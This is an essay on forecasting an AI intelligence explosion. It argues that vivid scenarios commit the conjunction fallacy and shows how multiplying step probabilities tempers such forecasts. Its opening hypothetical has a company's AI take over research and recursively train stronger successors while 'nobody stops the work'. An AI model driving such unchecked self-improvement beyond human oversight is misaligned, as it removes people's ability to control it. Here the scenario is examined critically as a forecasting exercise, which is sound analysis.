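A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In one such story, a company's AI takes over its research in 2028 and discovers a better training method. The next model finds an even better one, each model trains its successor in less time than the last, and within a year the company has a system far beyond any human. Each event seems to lead naturally to the next, but the story requires at least five things: the AI can do all the necessary research, its methods work on the largest models,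 the company has enough compute, training times keep falling, and nobody stops the work. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33%.

Psychologists call the underlying mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing but not more probable, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true.

Serious forecasts can obscure steps by combining them in a single "if". Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research stay as high as past estimates suggest and no other bottleneck appears. They examine the possible bottlenecks one by one, but they find the evidence on compute mixed and have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway"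 to an explosion, which means that the steps fit together, not that they are likely.

Wiblin is more explicit about the last step. He says nobody knows whether research at Anthropic would go only twice as fast, or ten or twenty times as fast, if AI replaced all of its staff. A probability estimate can include all of these outcomes, unlike a story, which can follow only one.

One way to guard against both mistakes is to estimate the chance of an explosion directly, then estimate it again from the steps and routes. If someone's direct estimate is 30% but the probabilities of their steps multiply to 1%, they may have missed a route or judged later steps without assuming the earlier ones. Their direct estimate may also be too high because they pictured a story and forgot how much it required.
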